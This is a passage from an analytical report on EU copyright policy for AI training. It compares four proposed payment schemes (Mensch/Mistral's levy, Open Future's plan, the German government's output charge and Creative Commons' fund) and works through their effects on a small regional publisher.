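On 3 December Germany and twelve other countries called for EU rules to be revised so that AI companies would have to pay creators, Satellifacts reports. 24 Orë's *Trembëdhjetë vende të BE-së kërkojnë që kompanitë e inteligjencës artificiale të paguajnë* (2026), an Albanian news report, confirms that they addressed the Commission. Why there were thirteen countries rather than fifteen is unclear, as is how this appeal relates to the one in November. Thirteen governments would be two short of a qualified majority.

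An obligation to pay is closer to a levy than anything reported from the November meeting. But these governments want companies to pay creators, while Mensch's fund would mainly finance new work. A remuneration right would meet their demand more directly and would not have to protect the companies from every claim over training.

### When a law could arrive

In May the Commission was considering a legislative proposal for early 2027, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026). Initiative Urheberrecht, a German alliance of authors' and performers' organisations, expected it in the first quarter. The Commission's work programme for 2027 reportedly schedules a package touching on copyright for the second quarter instead, but that date is unconfirmed. The Commission plans to publish a separate AI strategy for the creative sector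 in the first quarter.

The Commission will probably propose legislation, but this is not certain. Wolters Kluwer's *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?* says the call for evidence formally confirms that the Commission is planning legislation. The other post on the same blog notes that the call also allowed for non-legislative measures.

Officials may also be waiting for the Court of Justice. They wrote in their reply to Parliament that the Court would interpret Article 4 "in due course" in *Like Company v Google*. Szpunar has since advised the Court not to answer the questions about training. If the judges follow his advice, the Commission will have to decide what to propose without knowing what AI companies already owe.

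Parliament and the national governments will have to negotiate any proposal the Commission publishes. The 2019 Copyright Directive took 31 months from proposal to adoption, and countries then had about two years to write it into national law. At that pace, a proposal from the second quarter of 2027 would become law around the end of 2029, after the next European elections, and take effect in early 2032. The Commission could avoid most of that two-year wait by proposing a regulation, which applies directly in every member state.

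## Rival payment schemes put forward in autumn 2026

Three responses to the Commission's autumn consultation proposed new ways to make AI companies pay. Creative Commons, the non-profit whose free licences Wikipedia uses, asked for a levy in a single line of its *Key Issues* (2026), dated 19 October. Open Future published a much fuller plan on 10 November. The German government wants to charge companies for what their systems generate, according to a 27 November report by the news agency dpa, which cited the government's response before it was published.

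### Open Future's plan

Open Future took up Mistral's call for a content levy and consulted AI developers, including Mistral and the German image-generator company Black Forest Labs. It says the proposal is its own, which is credible because Keller had argued for a levy nine months before Mensch did. But Keller's 2025 version guaranteed creators an opt-out, while the new plan abolishes opt-outs for training on publicly available content, a change that suits AI developers.

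Open Future defends the plan by pointing out that the biggest AI developers and the biggest rights holders sign most licences today. A poet with two short books gets no deal, and neither does a start-up that can't afford a newspaper archive. Under a collective payment, the poet would have a claim to some money, and the start-up could train on the open web in return for a percentage of what it later earned.

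A company would owe Open Future's levy once it commercially supplied access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content. It would not matter where the company was based or had trained the model. Mensch's levy would cover almost the same companies, but it would also apply to one that had trained only on licensed books. Open Future would exempt that company, which fits the Court of Justice's rulings on private copying levies. Very few companies could benefit from the exemption, because nearly every large model has been trained on the open web.

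The levy would be a percentage of the company's EU revenue from supplying access to models. This definition is better than anything Mensch or Mistral offered, and it could avoid charging the same revenue twice. If the legal software firm buys 100,000 euros' worth of tokens from Mistral and sells its product to lawyers for a million euros, Mistral's 100,000 euros are clearly revenue from model access. The firm's million pays largely for software, legal content and support. At 1%, the fund could collect 1,000 euros from Mistral and nothing from the firm.

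The definition works less well when a company uses its own model inside another product. Google, for example, shows AI summaries next to search results, but nobody buys access to the model that writes them. Open Future would apparently treat such a company as if it had supplied access. It lists the unit for measuring this "deemed" access as an open question.

The amount owed could depend heavily on whether the levy is based on the value of the tokens or on subscription payments. Suppose a million Europeans each pay an office software company an extra 10 euros a month for an AI assistant, and each assistant writes 500,000 tokens a year. At Mistral's price of three euros per million output tokens, those tokens would be worth 1.5 million euros, and a 1% levy would raise 15,000 euros. If the law counted the extra subscription payments instead, the base would be 120 million euros and the levy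 would raise 1.2 million, eighty times as much.

### Paywalls instead of opt-outs

Under this plan, rights holders could keep work out of training only by restricting access to it. Content behind a paywall or another access control would stay outside the scheme, and publishers could still license it. A robots.txt file would no longer stop anyone from training on a page. This would at least end disputes over what a crawler should have been able to interpret, since a login page keeps a crawler out without needing to be interpreted.

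A paywall, like a robots.txt file, protects only the site that uses it. Someone could paste a novelist's chapters into a forum without her involvement. If the law treated the forum page as publicly available, she could claim payment but couldn't refuse the use of her work. If it didn't, companies would again have to recognise protected text in billions of scraped pages.

The rule would also be hard on writers who want to be widely read. A poet who publishes on her own website could not keep her poems from AI companies without also hiding them from most readers. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use and Protect*, Macpherson of Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, and Tumadóttir of Creative Commons (2026) warn that the web is already becoming less open as rights holders defend themselves with blocking, licences and lawsuits. They add that rights holders are most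 likely to hold back the most valuable material. A payment would give authors a reason to stay on the open web, though a weak one if it came to a few euros a year.

### Who could claim the money

Authors would have a legal claim to payment, which Mensch's proposal does not give them. An author could not waive this claim, so a publisher could not make her sign it away in the contract that transfers her other rights. Only a collecting society could exercise it for her, which would spare her from chasing OpenAI for a small sum by herself.

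Some people would not want the money, such as volunteers who publish photographs and articles under Creative Commons licences so that anyone can use them free. Creative Commons's standard attribution licence gives up royalties from collecting societies only where the law allows a waiver, so under Open Future's plan these volunteers would have a claim even if they did not want one. Most would probably never collect their share, and the law would have to specify what happened to it.

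The levy would go into a single EU fund. Most of the money would go to creators and rights holders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers, which ordinary licensing does not provide. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, reports the Amsterdam paper's point that fees for licences under Article 4 go to rights holders, who are not necessarily the authors.

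A "significant, fixed share" would go to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters, which look after much of the material used to train the models. The list Open Future published with the new paper does not include publicly funded AI systems, which Keller also wanted to support in 2025, and rights holders should welcome the omission.

The institutions' share could still cause legal trouble, because *Amazon v Austro-Mechana* requires such spending to benefit the people entitled to compensation, and a national library serves everybody. Legislators could say that this share is not compensation for copying, but then it would look more like a tax, which a single government might be able to block. Open Future has not specified the size of the shares, and a larger share for institutions would make this problem more serious.

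### Open models and chatbot answers

The plan would exempt research and the development of open-source models that are given away. Whoever supplied such a model commercially would pay the levy. If a European hosting firm sold access to a model released by a Chinese laboratory, the firm would owe the levy. Mensch left this case unresolved.

A bank that downloaded the same model and ran it for its own staff would presumably owe nothing, since nobody would be selling it access. The answer is less clear if the bank paid Mistral to adapt the model and keep it running. Mistral, which earns money from this kind of work, could argue that it was selling engineers' time. Open Future acknowledges that it has yet to decide where to draw the line for open models.

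The plan would not affect retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up a page while answering a question. Providers would need the same permission as now, and publishers could keep selling it, as they could under Mensch's plan. A newspaper could therefore charge chatbot providers to retrieve this morning's articles, even if it had no say over whether a model learned from last year's free ones.

Open Future's plan deals with two serious objections to Mensch's levy. It would give authors a claim to the money and exclude the archives that publishers sell. Members of the European Parliament would probably still object, because a newspaper that wanted to stay free to read would lose the right to refuse.

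### Creative Commons' fund

Creative Commons listed one levy, a "General open information ecosystem fund (levy, no remuneration right)", but named no payer, rate or base. AI companies would presumably pay. The line appears under the heading "Sustainability of the commons ecosystem" (the commons is the knowledge that people share freely), so the money would presumably go to projects such as Wikipedia and open archives.

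"No remuneration right" means that no author could demand money from the fund. Creative Commons probably opposes such a right on principle. A law that made companies pay authors whenever a machine learned from their work would treat learning from published material as something that requires payment, and the same rule might then be applied to researchers. Creative Commons wants researchers to have more freedom and asks the EU to clarify and broaden Article 3.

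Creators and publishers used to put material on the open web, and platforms gave them credit and readers in return. Macpherson and Tumadóttir argue that this bargain has broken down, most acutely with generative AI. In their view, AI companies owe something to the web as a whole, so nobody has to identify which works a model learned from.

Mensch's fund would have no individual claims either, but companies that paid would get legal protection, which Creative Commons does not offer. Under the Creative Commons proposal, a provider would have to pay the levy and still respect every opt-out. The organisation complains that companies do not respect tools such as robots.txt, and it wants an agreed standard for opt-outs and an EU register of them. It also wants people to be able to set conditions on access to their material and use voluntary licences.

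A charge that gives nobody a claim to payment looks much like a tax, so all 27 EU governments might have to agree to it. That requirement would be a serious drawback of keeping copyright out of the levy. The register has better prospects, since the Commission is already studying one.

### Germany's payment for output

The German government would charge for output, as Senftleben proposed in 2022. According to Schwarzkopp's *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten* (2026), companies such as Suno, Udio and Google, which has the music generator Lyria, would pay when their systems produced music that competed with human works. *Bundesregierung will KI-Anbieter zur Kasse bitten* (2026), from the public broadcaster's news programme tagesschau, gives the same condition for AI-generated content in general.

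Collecting societies would pass the money on only to rights holders who let AI companies train on their works for free. Anyone who refused could still negotiate a licence, and Schwarzkopp gives Warner Music's deal with Suno and Universal Music's with Udio as examples.

Stefanie Hubig, Germany's justice minister, outlined the idea at a copyright conference on 9 November. KIberblick's *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (2026), the fullest account of the plan, quotes her as saying that payment should depend on where AI generates content, "regardless of whether works are recognisable in the output". Authors would then not have to prove that a company trained on their work, which they can usually do only if the system reproduces it recognisably. The same difficulty prompted the Darcos bill.

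Hubig's other reason was that a European rule about training alone would not be enough, because the Munich court had applied American law to Suno's training in the United States. EU law applies to content generated in the EU, wherever the company trained its model.

This is a good argument, but if a songwriter in Munich uses a music generator that runs on computers in Virginia, it is debatable where the song is generated. German officials would need to define generation by the user's location, or charge for supplying the result to someone in the EU. Open Future avoids this difficulty by charging for commercial supply.

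Hubig had been more patient at the same annual conference in November 2025. Initiative Urheberrecht's *Neuer Wind im politischen Diskurs* (2025) reports that she wanted to discuss changes to the law if the licensing market did not pick up.

### A choice between permission and payment

The German rule about who gets the money does not fit the reason for collecting it. If companies pay because generated pictures compete with illustrators, then an illustrator who refused to let them train on her drawings faces the same competition as other illustrators. She arguably has a stronger complaint than they do, but the rule would give her nothing. The rule makes more sense if the payment is for training and the government collects it later, when the company has revenue in Europe.

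Senftleben (2026), in *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative*, compares individual licences with collective payments and considers how they might be combined. The German government would combine them by letting each rights holder choose between them. Authors had asked for more in February, when Initiative Urheberrecht's *Leitplanken für generative KI* (2026) called for an opt-in, under which companies could train only on works whose owners had agreed, and for a payment on output as well.

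Most authors would find it easy to choose free release. A poet whom no AI company will ever approach loses no income by releasing her work and might get a little money. KIberblick suggests that the government wants to make free release attractive to small rights holders like her. She would be better off than under Szpunar's reading of current law.

The amount companies should pay is harder to determine. Suppose a company with a music generator owes 10 million euros a year, and then labels and music publishers with 60% of the music opt out and sell the company licences. If it still owes 10 million, it pays twice for much the same thing, and the musicians who stayed in the scheme each get two and a half times as much. If the charge falls in proportion, the company owes 4 million, but the collecting society has to find out whose music the company has licensed. If every rights holder opted out,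 the company would owe nothing under a proportional charge, but under a fixed charge it would still owe 10 million euros that no musician could claim.

Companies would get much less protection than Mensch wants. They could train safely on released works, but anyone who had opted out could still sue them. The government also wants to make opting out easier, let rights holders check whether companies comply, and require anyone offering models in the EU to prove that they follow EU copyright law. These changes would make claims over training easier to win, whereas Mensch's proposal would end most of them. Hubig's remark also leaves open whether a company that had paid could still be liable if its system reproduced a song recognisably. GEMA is unlikely to give up that claim after winning two cases in Munich.

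According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Urheberrecht*, a justice ministry spokesman would not say how the government meant to enforce the charge against Chinese providers and referred to consultations at EU level. A provider with an office and paying customers in Europe should be fairly easy to bill. An advertising agency that downloads a Chinese open-weight model and makes pictures on its own computers is a bigger problem, because the provider earns nothing from the pictures and never sees them.

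The government itself warns that new rules could make base models, the general-purpose models that other products run on, more expensive or harder to get. KIberblick expects providers to add the charge to their prices.

### The collecting societies' part

Collecting societies, which would administer the money and deduct their costs, had put forward similar ideas before the government did. In *KI Regelungsansätze*, a talk at the November 2025 conference, Staats (2025) argued that generative AI is inconceivable without protected works, and that this applies to output as much as to training. Staats helps to run VG Wort, the German collecting society for writers and publishers. He outlined a right to payment that would not depend on recognisable copying, and stressed that this was his personal opinion.

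In a February statement to the Bundestag's culture committee, GEMA (2026) complained that AI-generated content competes more and more directly with human work. It wanted payment to cover output too, and said collecting societies could play "an important role", as KIberblick reports.

Hubig's wording is close to these proposals, but KIberblick found no proof that the government had borrowed the idea from the societies. She could just as easily have taken it from Senftleben's work. The societies' interest matters more to the rate and the deductions than to the origin of the idea. GEMA announced a licence for music generators in 2024 that would cost 30% of a provider's net income. If the societies helped set the German rate, a company like Suno could pay far more than the 1 to 1.5% of revenue that Mistral suggested.

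### Advertising copy, news summaries and code

The German government would charge for content that competes with human works, and so far nobody has defined this.

A furniture shop that has a chatbot write its product descriptions might otherwise have hired a copywriter. KIberblick regards advertising copy as a fairly clear case of AI replacing human work, which seems right. But if the owner would have written the descriptions himself, no copywriter lost work, and the chatbot's provider cannot know whether that is so. The law would have to classify content by type and ignore what each customer would otherwise have done.

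Even then, the copywriter might get nothing. Many slogans are too short for copyright protection, and clients often hold the rights to use longer texts. If a collecting society divided the money under its usual rules, much of the payment for the furniture shop's descriptions could go to journalists and novelists.

News summaries compete with human work even more directly. If someone asks a chatbot what parliament decided yesterday, it can condense three newspapers' reports into two paragraphs, and many readers will not open the articles. But anyone may use facts, and if the payment did not depend on recognisable wording, a provider would in effect owe money for reporting the news.

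The money could also go to the wrong newspaper. A newspaper that had opted out of training would get no share even if the chatbot had relied on its article that morning, while one that had released its articles would get a share even if the chatbot had not opened its site. The government sensibly treats the press as a separate problem. It wants to know whether EU copyright law has gaps where AI systems search for current articles and summarise them, and whether publishers can enforce their press right in practice.

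KIberblick describes the treatment of computer code as completely unclear. Read literally, the charge would cover code. EU law protects computer programs as literary works, and companies use AI to write code that they would otherwise pay programmers for. But the charge would raise plenty of money with no obvious way to pay it out, because employers normally own the code their staff write, few programmers belong to a collecting society, and much of the code that models were trained on was published under open-source licences.

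Leaving code out would be simpler but would raise less money. If a provider earned 100 million euros in the EU, with 30 million from writing, music and pictures and 40 million from programming, a 1% charge would raise 300,000 euros without code and 700,000 with it. Someone would also have to divide the revenue from a single chatbot subscription among these uses, probably from the provider's own records.

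The Berlin law professor Katharina de la Durantaye has also proposed a levy for cases where AI replaces human work, and she argues that base models do not replace it. Under her proposal, a legislature could put the levy on a copywriting tool or a music generator but not on the underlying model, which would ease the government's worry about expensive base models. The distinction is hard to apply to a general chatbot, which is a base model with a fairly thin product around it and can write a product description, a news summary and a program in one conversation.

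Mensch and Open Future propose charging the same percentage whatever the customer does with the model. A company would pay the same rate on revenue from sorting invoices as on revenue from generated novels. A flat rate is crude, but much cheaper to administer than one that varies by use.

### A small publisher under the four schemes

A publisher with four employees produces a regional history magazine. Its website has 2,000 free articles, and a paid archive holds 30,000 older ones. Freelancers wrote most of them. No AI company has contacted the publisher. On Szpunar's reading, nobody now owes it anything for training on the free articles, and opting out would not earn it any money.

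Under Mensch's scheme, the publisher would receive nothing for its existing articles. It could apply to the European fund for money to produce new ones, competing with film producers and other applicants. It probably could not refuse to let AI developers train on its free website. Its archive is presumably not "accessible on the web" in Mensch's sense, so the publisher could still license or withhold it.

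Under Open Future's plan, the publisher and its freelancers could claim payment for the free articles. If the fund received the $150 million a year that OpenAI and Anthropic might owe at 1%, and 70% went to rights holders, they would share $105 million. A magazine whose articles accounted for one part in 100,000 of that would earn $1,050 a year, and its freelancers would be entitled to some of it. The publisher could refuse training on the free articles only by putting them behind the paywall too, and it would lose readers as a result. The archive would stay outside the scheme, so the publisher could sell it or refuse to.

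The German government's proposal would let the publisher refuse to allow AI training on any of its content. But refusing would earn the publisher money only if an AI company wanted a licence, and none has ever asked for one. The publisher would do better by releasing its free articles for training and taking a share of the output payments.

For this publisher, the most important unanswered question is whether it could release the website and hold back the archive. If it could choose work by work, it would get payments for the free articles and keep the archive to sell later. If it had to make one choice for everything, it could get a share only by letting AI companies train on 30,000 archived articles for free.

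Creative Commons would let the publisher refuse too, using a common standard and a register. The publisher could license its archive voluntarily but would have no claim on the fund. A free history website might qualify for support as part of the open information ecosystem, but nobody has written the rules.

None of the four schemes would by itself pay a publisher when a chatbot looks up one of its articles to answer a question. The publisher would still have to license its articles, block the crawler or rely on its press publishers' right.

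For a publisher this small, Open Future's plan is probably the best. The publisher would give up an opt-out that has never earned it anything, get a modest claim in return, and keep control of its archive, which is the only thing it could plausibly sell. A publisher that objected to AI training on principle would do better under the German or the Creative Commons scheme.

| | Mensch | Open Future | German government | Creative Commons |
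|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | Commercial providers of AI models in Europe | Companies that commercially supply access to AI models in the EU | Providers of generative AI services | Unspecified, presumably AI companies |
| Trigger | Placing a model on the European market or putting it into service there | Commercial supply of access to a model trained on publicly available content | Generating content that competes with human works | Unspecified |
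| Base | A share of revenue, presumably from Europe | A percentage of EU revenue from supplying model access | Unclear | Unspecified |
| Recipients | A central fund for new content and the cultural sectors, with no individual claims | Mostly creators and rights holders, through collecting societies; a fixed share for libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters | Rights holders who allow free training on their works, through collecting societies | A fund for the open information ecosystem, with no individual claims |
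| Right to refuse training | Apparently none for material accessible on the web | Only through a paywall or another access control | Yes, but those who refuse get no share of the payment | Yes, with a common standard and an EU register |
| Liability shield | Yes, for training on material accessible on the web | Opt-outs would no longer apply to training on publicly available content | No general shield; companies could train on released works | None |
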